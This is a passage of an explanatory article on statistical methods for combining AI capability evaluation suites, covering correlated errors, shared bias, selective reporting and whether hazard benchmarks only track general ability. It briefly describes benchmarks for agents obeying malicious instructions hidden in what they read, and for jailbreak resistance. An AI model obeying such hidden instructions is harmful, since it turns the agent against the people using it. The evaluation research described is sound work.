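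*Multiethnic meta-analysis identifies ancestry-specific and cross-ancestry loci for pulmonary function* shows the trade-off on real data. The fixed-effect analysis found 47 significant regions of the genome. The Han–Eskin test found 37 of those regions, plus six that the fixed-effect analysis had narrowly missed.

After a significant pooled result, the analyst still has to work out which studies have the effect. Han and Eskin (2012), in *Interpreting Meta-Analyses of Genome-Wide Association Studies*, argue that each study's p-value is a poor guide, since a small study can have a large p-value whether or not the effect exists there. They instead estimate the probability that the effect is present in each study. A developer could use these probabilities to separate suites where there is probably no gain from suites too small to tell.

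### Mixed models and small suites

The same reasoning applies to the items within a suite. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, give the full argument for NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Suppose a model passes 25 of a suite's 50 items every time and fails the other 25 every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, with no sampling error, but its generalized accuracy is uncertain by about 7 points, because another 50 items of the same kind might include more that it can do.

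If the tester runs each of n items r times, the variance of the estimated generalized accuracy is

(B + W/r)/n,

where B is the variance between questions in the model's true pass rate, and W is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. Extra runs reduce only W, much as extra items reduce only s² in a random-effects analysis of suites. For benchmark accuracy the variance is W/(rn), and B drops out. NIST notes that the usual standard error, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, is therefore too large for benchmark accuracy, though valid for generalized accuracy.

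Keller and colleagues recommend *generalized linear mixed models*, which other fields use widely but AI evaluators rarely do. A simple version is

log-odds of a pass = ability of the model + easiness of the question,

with the question terms drawn from a bell curve. They applied this approach to 22 language models on three general benchmarks. The mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averages, but with narrower intervals. They need more assumptions to do so, some of which the analyst can check.

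A mixed model can also show where more testing would help. A set of AI models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. Scores varied more between questions on the penguin task, while repeated answers to the same question were less consistent on the fallacy task. Writing more questions would therefore improve the estimate of generalized accuracy on the penguin task, but repeated runs would help relatively more on the fallacy task.

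Hierarchical models extend this to several suites at once. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a Bayesian version from the UK AI Security Institute, intended partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It uses *partial pooling*, which moves each suite's estimate toward the common average. In the simplest case, the fraction of the distance it moves is

s_i²/(s_i² + τ²).

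With standard errors of 3 points and τ = 10, the estimate for the suite with a measured gain of 22 moves only 8% of the way toward the average of 5, to 20.6. If that suite's standard error were 10, the estimate would move halfway, to 13.5. Estimates for small suites depend more on the other suites' results because their own results are less reliable.

Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items, where it scored about 47%, and 6,768 reasoning items, where it scored about 84%. Pooling every item gives an overall score of 78%, close to the reasoning score mainly because the reasoning benchmarks have more items. The hierarchical model estimated an overall score midway between the coding and reasoning scores, with an interval wide enough to include both.

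They also criticize safety thresholds that rely on a single number, because a threshold of 25% would treat a score of 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous. A Bayesian analysis instead gives the probability that a model's true pass rate exceeds the threshold. If a model passes 7 of 20 items, and every true pass rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that its true pass rate exceeds 25% is 87%.

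The prior for the spread between domains needs care when data are scarce. In the Claude example, its scale was 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points near a 50% pass rate. The two domains differed by 37 points, but there were thousands of items, enough to override the prior. With 20 items per domain, a spread of 0.1 would pull each estimate about 95% of the way to the common average and could hide a real difference between the domains. An analyst with few suites should repeat the calculation with a wider prior.

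The other is the rule for declaring two models equivalent, which requires one model's 95% interval to lie within the other's. A model that passes 10 of 20 items has an interval of roughly 30% to 70%. That contains the interval for a model that passes 600 of 1,000, so they count as equivalent under the rule, even though the first suite was too small to show whether they are.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

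A random-effects analysis estimates the average of a population, but for AI suites that population is hard to define. Developers choose suites that they can afford, that earlier models did not pass, or that partners offer. Medical studies are not a random sample either, but they usually concern one treatment and one disease. If developers drop each suite once models master it, the remaining suites have the most room for improvement, and their average gain may overstate the gain on other tasks.

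The change in odds that a percentage-point gain represents also depends on a suite's starting score. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of a pass by 1.5, while a rise from 85% to 95% multiplies them by 3.4. Eight suites can show identical gains in points and very different gains in odds, or the reverse, so the estimate of τ depends on the scale. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks in this area are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks. A suite of mostly solved items can therefore show a small gain in points even when the model has improved a lot on the items that are still informative.

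Evaluations also differ between laboratories. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October report from the AI governance research group GovAI, says that biological evaluations are hard to compare across providers because methods, baselines and reporting formats all differ. Current requirements let each provider decide much of this, and the report recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps.

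The number of attempts alone can change a result completely. Suppose an earlier model has a 20% chance of solving each item in a single attempt, and the new model has a 30% chance. If attempts are independent and one success is enough, the measured gain is

- 10 points with one attempt
- 16 points with five attempts
- 1 point with 20 attempts, when both models solve nearly everything.

A statistician could adjust for the number of attempts if it varied independently of everything else. But the laboratory that allows more attempts may also provide better tools, write longer prompts and compare the model with a weaker baseline. When two laboratories differ in all four ways, no analysis of their eight suites can show which of the four caused a difference in the results. *Heterogeneity in Meta-Analyses of Genome-Wide Association Investigations* points out that even in genetics, variation between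 studies can reflect biases and errors as well as genuine differences. τ measures their combined effect without separating them.

Results from the same laboratory also tend to share its quirks, so eight suites from two laboratories provide less information than eight suites from eight laboratories. Suppose that half of the variance of 100 is between laboratories, and that two laboratories run four suites each. The standard error of the average gain is then √(50/2 + 50/8 + 9/8) = 5.7 points, compared with 3.7 in the original example. Adding suites at the same two laboratories cannot reduce it below 5 points.

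Some of these problems disappear if each laboratory tests both models in the same way and the analyst pools only the differences. This requires detailed reporting, because an outside analyst cannot tell whether two scores are comparable without details such as the prompts, tools and number of attempts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard called STREAM to see which details of their chemical and biological evaluations they included.

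### A trial with 153 novices

A laboratory trial shows how much a pooled estimate can depend on these choices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The tasks used harmless materials and together modeled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers turned off.

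The primary outcome was completing the three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%; one-sided p = 0.76). The trial was designed to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. Because so few people completed the tasks, it had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, so the null result does not rule out a substantial effect.

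The individual tasks were more favorable to AI, though none of the differences was significant among all participants.

| Task | Difference with AI, in points (95% interval) | Risk ratio | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 | 0.19 |
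| RNA quantification | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 | 0.29 |

Stouffer's method combines the five p-values into a single value of 0.11, which is probably too small because the same people attempted all the tasks and their results are correlated. With rough standard errors taken from the intervals, Q is about 3.0 on four degrees of freedom, so the DerSimonian–Laird estimate of τ is zero. With only five imprecise results, the estimate could easily be zero even if the true spread were large.

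Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks with a hierarchical Bayesian model that allowed for differences between tasks and between participants. For a typical task of this kind, including ones outside the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of a positive effect at 85.5%. They take the upper limit as evidence against average effects larger than about 2.6-fold.

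The pooled analysis is the most informative summary of the final outcomes, but it relies on strong assumptions. Hong and colleagues decided on it after seeing that few people had finished the tasks, and chose between four models by how well each predicted held-out results. Allowing for differences between participants improved the predictive score greatly, from about −363 to −309. Partial pooling across tasks improved it only from −310.8 to −309.0, with standard errors of about 16 on each score, so the data provide little evidence about how similar the tasks are. The prediction for a new task also treats the five tasks as a sample from a wider population, although they were steps chosen to represent one workflow.

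The results for partial progress were more consistent. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and for each task the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. The 21 steps are not independent evidence, because people who fail an early step cannot reach the later ones.

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported a far larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. Access to AI multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87) and raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a long-form virology benchmark, however, novices scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it, which was not a meaningful difference.

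A random-effects model could combine both studies, but with two results the Hartung–Knapp method has one degree of freedom, so a two-sided test at the 5% level requires a t-statistic of 12.7. The average would also be hard to interpret, because it would describe a task somewhere between answering virology questions and growing cells. Reporting the two effects separately is more useful to a developer who needs to know which steps AI makes easier.

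## Shared questions, repeated suites and missing results

A random-effects model lets the true gains differ between suites, but it usually still assumes that the chance errors are independent and that the analyst has every result. Capability evaluations often break both assumptions. *Correlated sampling error* arises when suites share questions, graders or a human baseline, so the same chance error affects several results. *Shared bias* is a flaw, such as weak elicitation or leaked questions, that shifts every suite in the same direction and would do so again if the tests were repeated. *Selective reporting* means the published suites differ systematically from the unpublished ones. An analyst who knows the correlation can correct for it, but no formula applied to the scores can remove a shared bias, and an outsider can do little about results that a developer never publishes.

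### How correlation changes Stouffer's test

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Under the global null, k z-scores have k variances of 1. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, they also have k(k − 1) covariances of ρ. Stouffer's statistic divides the sum by √k, which divides its variance by k, so

Var(ΣZ_i/√k) = [k + k(k − 1)ρ]/k = 1 + (k − 1)ρ.

With eight suites and ρ = 0.3, the variance is 3.1 instead of 1, and a nominal 5% test rejects a true global null 17.5% of the time. Dividing the statistic by √3.1 corrects this. In the running example, the correction lowers z from 2.83 to 1.61 and raises the one-sided p-value from 0.0023 to 0.054. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. Its last column assumes δ = 1 on every suite.

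| Correlation ρ | False-positive rate without correction | Corrected p-value | Power of the corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.0023 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.015 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 17.5% | 0.054 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 0.091 | 38% |
| 1 | 28% | 0.16 | 26% |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between suites, eight suites provide as much evidence of a common effect as 8/3.1, or 2.6, independent ones. Adding more suites with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, or 3.3.

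Shared errors raise the false-positive rate of the omnibus test less than that of Stouffer's test. A shared error pushes all the scores the same way, which is the pattern Stouffer's test is designed to detect. The variance of the summed chi-square depends on ρ², and at ρ = 0.3 the omnibus test's false-positive rate rises only to 7 or 8%.

Shared questions can easily produce a correlation of 0.3. If two 50-item suites have 15 items in common and count the same answers to them, their errors have a correlation of 15/50. A shared baseline can produce a higher correlation. If one small group of experts provides the human baseline for every suite and the group is weak, every z-score goes up. If this shared error is as large as the error in the model's own score, ρ is 0.5. *Uncovering Oncogenic Mechanisms of Tumor Suppressor Genes in Breast Cancer Multi-Omics Data* describes a real case in which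 comparisons for several studies used the same data on normal breast tissue, which correlated the p-values and inflated Fisher's statistic.

### Corrections that use the correlation

When correlations and weights vary, the corrected Stouffer statistic is

Z = Σw_iZ_i / √(Σ_iΣ_j w_iw_jρ_ij),

where ρ_ij is the correlation between suites i and j, and ρ_ii is 1. It keeps the one-degree-of-freedom test's focus on agreement, and loses only the power that was never really there.

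*Brown's method* does the same for Fisher's statistic, which is what the breast cancer researchers used. Correlation leaves the statistic's mean at 2k but raises its variance above 4k. Brown's method therefore compares it with a chi-square distribution that has f degrees of freedom and is stretched by a factor c, where

c = Var/(2 · mean) and f = 2 · mean²/Var.

For eight suites with ρ = 0.3, the variance is about 90 instead of 32, which gives c = 2.8 and f = 5.7. Fisher's p-value in the running example rises from 0.021 to about 0.09.

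In *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022) tested these corrections on simulated traits for 30,910 human genes. Brown's method averaged a 5% false-positive rate, and its rate varied least from gene to gene. The corrected Stouffer test's rate was slightly above 5%. The study used two-sided p-values, which require a different covariance formula in Brown's method, and the one-sided formula did worse.

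They also tested a popular shortcut, which estimates an "effective number of tests" from the correlation matrix and uses it in place of k. None of the versions they tried brought Stouffer's or Fisher's false-positive rate close enough to 5%. The reason may be that the formulas overestimate the effective number. In the running example, with eight suites and ρ = 0.3, three of them give between 6 and 7.4, while the variance calculation gives 2.6. Using 6 instead of 2.6 would give a Stouffer p-value of 0.007 instead of 0.054.

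Finding ρ is the harder problem. Ota (2026), in *Fixed-level calibration of the Cauchy combination test*, estimates it as 1 minus the sample variance of the z-scores, because a shared error makes the scores cluster. This works for thousands of tests under the global null. In the running example, the eight scores are identical, so the estimate would be 1. If the true effects differ between suites, the scores spread out and the estimate can be zero even when the errors are strongly correlated.

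Item-level data help more because they allow a permutation test. Under the null hypothesis that the models are equally able, the analyst decides at random whether to swap their answers to each question, applies the same choice in every suite that uses the question, and recomputes the combined statistic. Repeating this thousands of times gives a null distribution that accounts for the overlap between suites, but not for a shared source of random variation that the analyst has overlooked. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can verify independence from a finished table of scores. Even runs with different random seeds may be dependent if they share a cache, the state of the provider's system or randomness in the grader.

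### Methods for unknown correlation

Several methods can be used without knowing the correlation between suites. The *Cauchy combination test* applies the Fisher ensemble's averaging step to the suites themselves. Each p-value becomes tan[π(½ − p)], and under the null the average of these values follows a Cauchy distribution whether they are independent or identical. The *harmonic mean p-value* is k/Σ(1/p_i). *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) gives multipliers that make ordinary averages of p-values valid under any dependence. The multiplier is 2 for the arithmetic mean and e (2.718) for the geometric mean. For the harmonic mean it grows roughly as ln k and is about 4.25 for eight suites.

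The table applies these methods to two of the earlier patterns.

| Method | All eight at z = 1 | One at 4, seven at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stouffer, corrected for ρ = 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.21 |
| Brown, ρ = 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Cauchy combination | 0.16 | 0.00025 |
| Harmonic mean, taken directly | 0.16 | 0.00025 |
| Arithmetic mean × 2 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Geometric mean × e | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Harmonic mean × 4.25 | 0.67 | 0.0011 |
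| Bonferroni (smallest p-value × 8) | 1 | 0.00025 |

Only the methods that use the correlation gain anything from the agreement of the eight suites. If nothing is known about the dependence, the eight suites could all be copies of one suite, and eight copies of a p-value of 0.16 are no stronger evidence than one. A method that is valid under every kind of dependence can therefore never give a combined p-value below the smallest individual one. Vovk, Wang and Wang (2020), in *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, found that some classic rules can be strictly improved, but no improvement can lower this limit.

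The Cauchy and harmonic mean methods behave much like Tippett's, since one tiny p-value dominates the result. They suit a developer who is looking for a narrow skill in suites whose overlap is unknown. The Cauchy test has another weakness when the p-values are one-sided. A suite with z = −4, perhaps because the model refused its tasks, exactly cancels a suite with z = 4. Chen (2022), in *Robust tests for combining p-values under arbitrary dependency structures*, found conditions in which the Cauchy test has much less power than a test based on the smallest p-value, and others in which it has no power.

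These two methods also do not always keep false positives at 5%. Daniel Wilson, who proposed the modern version of the harmonic mean test in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, described it as robust to positive dependence. Goeman, Rosenblatt and Nichols replied with a model of dependence in which a nominal 5% test gave false positives 9% of the time. They also claimed to have found four errors in the paper. In *Trade-offs in model averaging using multilevel tests*, Wilson (2019) disputed all four, having already corrected two others, but accepted the 9% figure as an important limitation. He argued that the test is robust as the significance level approaches zero, though not necessarily at 5%.

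Later theory supports both sides. Chakraborty, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *On the Universal Calibration of Heavy-tailed Combination Tests*, proved that as the significance level shrinks, the harmonic mean test reaches the right false-positive rate under a very wide range of dependence, and that no other test in its class does. The Cauchy test often rejects too rarely in that limit. But Ota showed that at a fixed 5% level, the Cauchy test can reject far too often. In simulations with at least 20,000 p-values, a correlation of about 0.1 was enough to raise the false-positive rate above 15%. Ota's correction, which raises the threshold, kept it below about 7.5%. A developer has far fewer suites than that, but the critics' concern still applies to anyone testing at 5%.

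Both methods also need very small p-values to be accurate. *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that the usual guarantees assume exact p-values, and that a normal approximation with a small absolute error can still be badly wrong in the tail. With 50 pass-or-fail items per suite, an exact test is safer.

### Averaging e-values

An *e-value* is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Under the null, the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 5%, so 20 is the threshold for a 5% test. A likelihood ratio is one example. If the developer plans for an effect of δ = 1, the e-value for a suite is exp(z − ½), which is 1.65 when z = 1.

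If the eight suites are independent, the analyst can multiply their e-values, and the product of 55 easily passes the threshold. If the dependence is unknown, the analyst can average them instead. The average is still a valid e-value because its expected value is the average of the individual expected values, however the suites are related. But here the average is only 1.65. *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) reports that essentially no other symmetric rule beats the average under arbitrary dependence, so switching to e-values does not avoid the limit on p-values.

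A compromise is possible when the analyst knows which results are related. Gao and colleagues divide a benchmark into blocks, such as the turns of one conversation. They average the scores within each block, where results may depend on each other in any way, and multiply the evidence across blocks, which they assume are independent. An analyst could do the same with suites by averaging e-values within each laboratory and multiplying the averages across laboratories. Two laboratories with four suites each would then have a combined e-value of 1.65², or about 2.7.

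The main advantage of e-values is that testers can check the results as they arrive and stop when they like. Gao and colleagues' method controls the error rate across all of these checks. After two complete runs of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they established which model was better in 41 of 45 pairs. These conclusions concern benchmark accuracy, not generalized accuracy.

### Bias in every suite

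Suppose each measured gain is the sum of the true gain, a bias b shared by all the suites, and chance error. Averaging more suites shrinks the chance error but leaves b unchanged. In the invented example, if leaked questions in the new model's training data raised its score by 5 points on every suite, with no true gain, each δ would be 0.5. Stouffer's test would then wrongly indicate greater capability 41% of the time with eight suites and 88% of the time with 32.

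The opposite error is more dangerous. If the new model is truly 10 points better but weak prompts lower its score by 10 points on every suite, δ is zero on all of them. The test will then detect the improvement only 5% of the time, no matter how many suites the developer adds.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one removes any bias that affects both equally. It doesn't remove the bias that arises when testers have spent months tuning prompts for the old model and days on the new one, or when only the new model's training data included the questions. Comparing a model with a fixed threshold removes none of the bias.

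Correlation corrections don't solve this problem either, because they widen the null distribution but leave it centered on zero, and a bias moves the center. An analyst can calculate how large a bias would change the conclusion. The eight suites have an average gain of 10 points with a standard error of 3.5, so a shared upward bias of just over 4 points would make the result non-significant. To learn whether such a bias exists, testers need new evidence, for example from private questions, better elicitation or a different grader.

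### Weighting repeated benchmarks

Equal weights give a repeated suite extra influence. Suppose an analyst has eight independent suites but unknowingly lists one five times, making 12 entries. Under the global null, the variance of the summed z-scores is 7 + 5² = 32 instead of the assumed 12, and Stouffer's test rejects 16% of the time.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, study a related problem in ranking models. They collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, only 10.3% of the possible combinations. For each benchmark, they fitted a curve that predicts the score from a model's general ability θ,

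expected score = Φ(a_i(θ − b_i)),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, b_i is the benchmark's difficulty and a_i is how sharply it separates models. This lets easy and hard benchmarks share one scale. They then chose each model's θ to fit its reported scores, giving less weight to benchmarks with many close neighbors.

A language model turned each benchmark's description into a vector so that neighbors could be found by distance. Two descriptions at distance d have similarity exp(−d²/2h²), where h sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. A benchmark's density is the sum of its similarities to all the benchmarks, including itself, and its weight is 1 divided by its density. Five identical entries with no other neighbors each have a density of 5 and a weight of 1/5, so together they count as one benchmark.

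Lin and Lin tested the density weights on eight benchmarks, adding four copies of one benchmark at a time and ranking the models again. Models moved by 1.95 places on average with equal weights and by 0.63 with density weights. But density weights moved models more than equal weights did when only a quarter of the models with a score on the original also had scores on the copies. If a model had a score only on the original, that score then counted for only a fifth of its intended weight. Calculating the density separately for each model, from the benchmarks it had scores on, fixed this.

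The weights made rankings more stable but did not clearly improve predictions of held-out benchmark results. They are also a poor guide to correlated errors, because descriptions show what a benchmark is about, while correlated errors come from shared questions, people or procedures. Two virology suites with separate questions and graders can have independent errors, and a virology suite can share a faulty grader with a coding suite. Lin and Lin checked this on another collection, BIG-bench, by measuring whether benchmarks with similar descriptions had similar residuals (departures from the scores the curves predicted). The association was 0.014, with an interval from −0.028 to 0.061. In their simulations, copies did not improve accuracy, but fresh measurements of the same skill did. An analyst who downweights a new suite because its topic is familiar may therefore discard real evidence.

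A correlation correction is still necessary with the weights, even for exact copies. In the 12-entry example, giving each of the five copies a weight of one-fifth lowers the false-positive rate from 16% to 6%. Reaching 5% requires the full formula with ρ_ij = 1 between copies.

### Missing suites

Developers leave out suites for many reasons, so a low reporting rate does not prove concealment. Some benchmarks didn't exist when a model came out, and others cost too much to run. Omitting a suite biases a pooled test if the decision to omit it depends on the result. Lin and Lin caution that unreported scores may follow a different distribution, and that they cannot determine from their data how developers chose what to report.

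Missing results can bias a pooled test in either direction. A developer advertising a model's skill may drop its worst results. If δ is 0 on all eight suites, leaving out the two lowest z-scores raises the false-positive rate of Stouffer's test from 5% to about 22%. A developer who wants a hazardous model to look safe has an incentive to drop its best results. If δ is 1 on all eight suites and the developer omits each one that is significant on its own, the test's power falls from 88% to roughly 35%.

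A preregistered list of suites prevents both kinds of omission if the developer reports every suite on it, including failed runs. The list should also fix the reference, the number of attempts and the rule for abandoning a suite. It cannot stop a developer from listing only suites that are unlikely to reveal the capability, and it does not correct shared bias. Full reporting lets outsiders try other weights and tests, but only on the suites that were run.

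A list also shows which results are missing, so an analyst can calculate how much they matter. Suppose six of eight planned suites each have z = 1 and two are missing. Stouffer's test is significant at the 5% level if the eight scores sum to at least 4.65, so the result stays significant if the two missing scores average at least −0.67.

When nobody knows how many suites are missing, analysts sometimes use the *fail-safe number*, which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed in 1979. It is the number of unpublished results averaging z = 0 that would make Stouffer's test non-significant:

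N = (ΣZ_i)²/1.645² − k.

For the running example this is 64/2.71 − 8 = 15.7, so 16 hidden suites would be enough. Under Rosenthal's rule of thumb, a result is robust only if N exceeds 5k + 10, which is 50 here.

The fail-safe number can mislead because it assumes that the hidden results average zero, which is rarely true when results are omitted selectively. If the hidden z-scores average −0.5, five hidden suites are enough to make the pooled result non-significant, instead of 16. The formula also assumes that the suites are independent. If they are correlated at ρ = 0.3, the pooled result is non-significant even with nothing hidden. Most importantly for hazardous capabilities, the fail-safe number applies only to positive findings. If eight published suites each have z = 0.3, Stouffer's p-value is 0.20 and the fail-safe number doesn't apply, but a single unpublished suite with z = 4 would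 lower the p-value to 0.016.

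## Whether the pooled result measures the hazard or general ability

Stouffer's test detects whatever the suites have in common, even if a developer reports every suite and an analyst corrects for every correlation. Eight virology suites all test virology, but they also require a model to read long questions, follow instructions and reason through problems. A new model that reads and reasons better but knows no more virology will probably gain a little on all eight. A one-degree-of-freedom test is especially good at detecting small gains in the same direction, so a general improvement can easily produce a significant result that looks like a gain in virology.

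### Construct validity

A *construct* is something that testers want to measure but cannot measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning or skill at virology. A suite has *construct validity* to the extent that its scores reflect the intended construct. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, borrows two kinds of evidence for this from psychology. *Convergent evidence* is agreement between suites that should measure the same thing. For example, a model that does well on one hard mathematics benchmark should do well on another. *Discriminant evidence* is weaker agreement with suites that should measure something else. If mathematics scores correlate as strongly with history trivia scores as with each other, testers have no grounds for claiming a separate mathematical ability.

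If eight hazard suites all show a gain, they provide at most convergent evidence. Discriminant evidence, which is needed to distinguish a gain specific to the hazard from a gain in general ability, has to come from suites unrelated to the hazard.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks track general ability. They scored 26 chat models on ordinary knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and computed the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most, which accounted for 71% of the variance. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with this component, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one.

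Their data also included WMDP, which tests knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Accuracy on its three parts had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 with the general component. That component explains 71% of the variance, so its typical correlation with the benchmarks used to build it is √0.71, or 0.84. WMDP scores therefore tracked general ability about as closely as scores on ordinary school and science questions did. Ren and colleagues warn of the *jangle fallacy*, the mistake of thinking that two tests measure different things because they have different names.

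### One scale for many suites

To separate a hazardous skill from general ability, an analyst needs a measure of general ability. The best-known one is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Each benchmark has a curve like those that Lin and Lin fitted, but with a logistic function in place of the cumulative bell curve:

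expected score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where C is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its *discrimination*, or steepness. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose two benchmarks both have α = 2, with difficulties of 0 and 2. A model with an ability of 2 scores 98% on the first and 50% on the second. Raising its ability to 2.5 adds 1 point to the first score and 23 points to the second, so both gains represent the same improvement on the ability scale.

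Ho and colleagues fitted the curves and abilities together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks, provided there is enough overlap across the whole collection. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary. In the public version, described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 (medium) has 150. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

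A change in this ability number is closely related to Stouffer's weighted statistic. Suppose an analyst already has the curves, and the new model's ability exceeds the reference's by a small amount Δ. The expected gain on suite i is then g_iΔ, where g_i = α_i p_i(1 − p_i) is the slope of the curve at the reference's pass rate p_i. The analyst finds the Δ that best fits the measured gains, allowing for their standard errors s_i, and divides it by its own standard error. The result is

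Z = Σ(g_i/s_i)Z_i / √(Σ(g_i/s_i)²).

This is the weighted Stouffer statistic with weights g_i/s_i. It has one degree of freedom, and if all the slopes are equal, the weights reduce to 1/s_i. Nearly solved suites have little influence because their curves are almost flat. In the two-benchmark example, the curve is 14 times as steep on the half-solved benchmark.

The published index differs from this ideal in two ways. Ho and colleagues fit average scores without weighting them by number of questions, so splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight. They also fit all the models at once, so a model's own scores affect the curves. An analyst who wants a valid p-value should fit the curves to other models first.

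Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model's abilities, but for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, predictions based on that number explained 71% of the variance on average. Lin and Lin similarly found that one ability ranking had an average rank correlation of about 0.8 with rankings on benchmarks left out of the fit.

The remaining differences between actual and predicted scores correspond to the disagreement part of the omnibus statistic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. If a model were unusually good at virology, that would also appear mostly in these differences, and the ability number might not reflect it.

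One solution is to fit a separate scale for the hazard, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does for cyber capability. On CAISI's scales, 400 points represent a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, so the running example's rise from 50% to 60% would be about 70 points. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates this Chinese model level with GPT-5.2 overall, but with the more recent Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 was significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on one of CAISI's software-engineering benchmarks, which suggests that its cyber score reflects more than coding ability. However, a hazard scale draws on fewer suites. For another Chinese model, Kimi K3, CAISI and its British counterpart had results from only one cyber benchmark, with 41 tasks, and the confidence interval was wider than for other models.

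### How much of the variation is general

How much of the variation counts as general ability depends partly on the statistical model. Kearns analyzed 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. A standard linear factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected the models' size.

Kearns therefore built a *structured capabilities model*, in which size influences several abilities, and these in turn influence scores through a logistic curve. Its two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance, so no single factor dominated. This seems to be due more to the curve than to the size term, because the figures were almost the same (41% and 37%) when Kearns fitted the logistic version without size.

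The structured model also predicted scores on held-out subtasks with a lower average squared error than a method based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47). The difference was not significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. Developers usually have far fewer AI models than Kearns did. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, 2026) examines when ability models of this kind can distort conclusions about benchmarks, including when there are few AI models or their abilities do not follow a bell curve.

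### An audit of safety benchmarks

In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues looked for both kinds of evidence in four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognize unsafe behavior in records of agents' actions. Wang and colleagues ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and 18 of them had usable results on every benchmark except AgentDojo, which only five completed. They measured general ability by combining scores on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge.

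AgentHarm had the clearest convergent evidence. After adjustment for general ability, its safety scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 across 19 models (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97) with a separate test of whether models resist *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around their safeguards. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation provides little evidence about safety in general.

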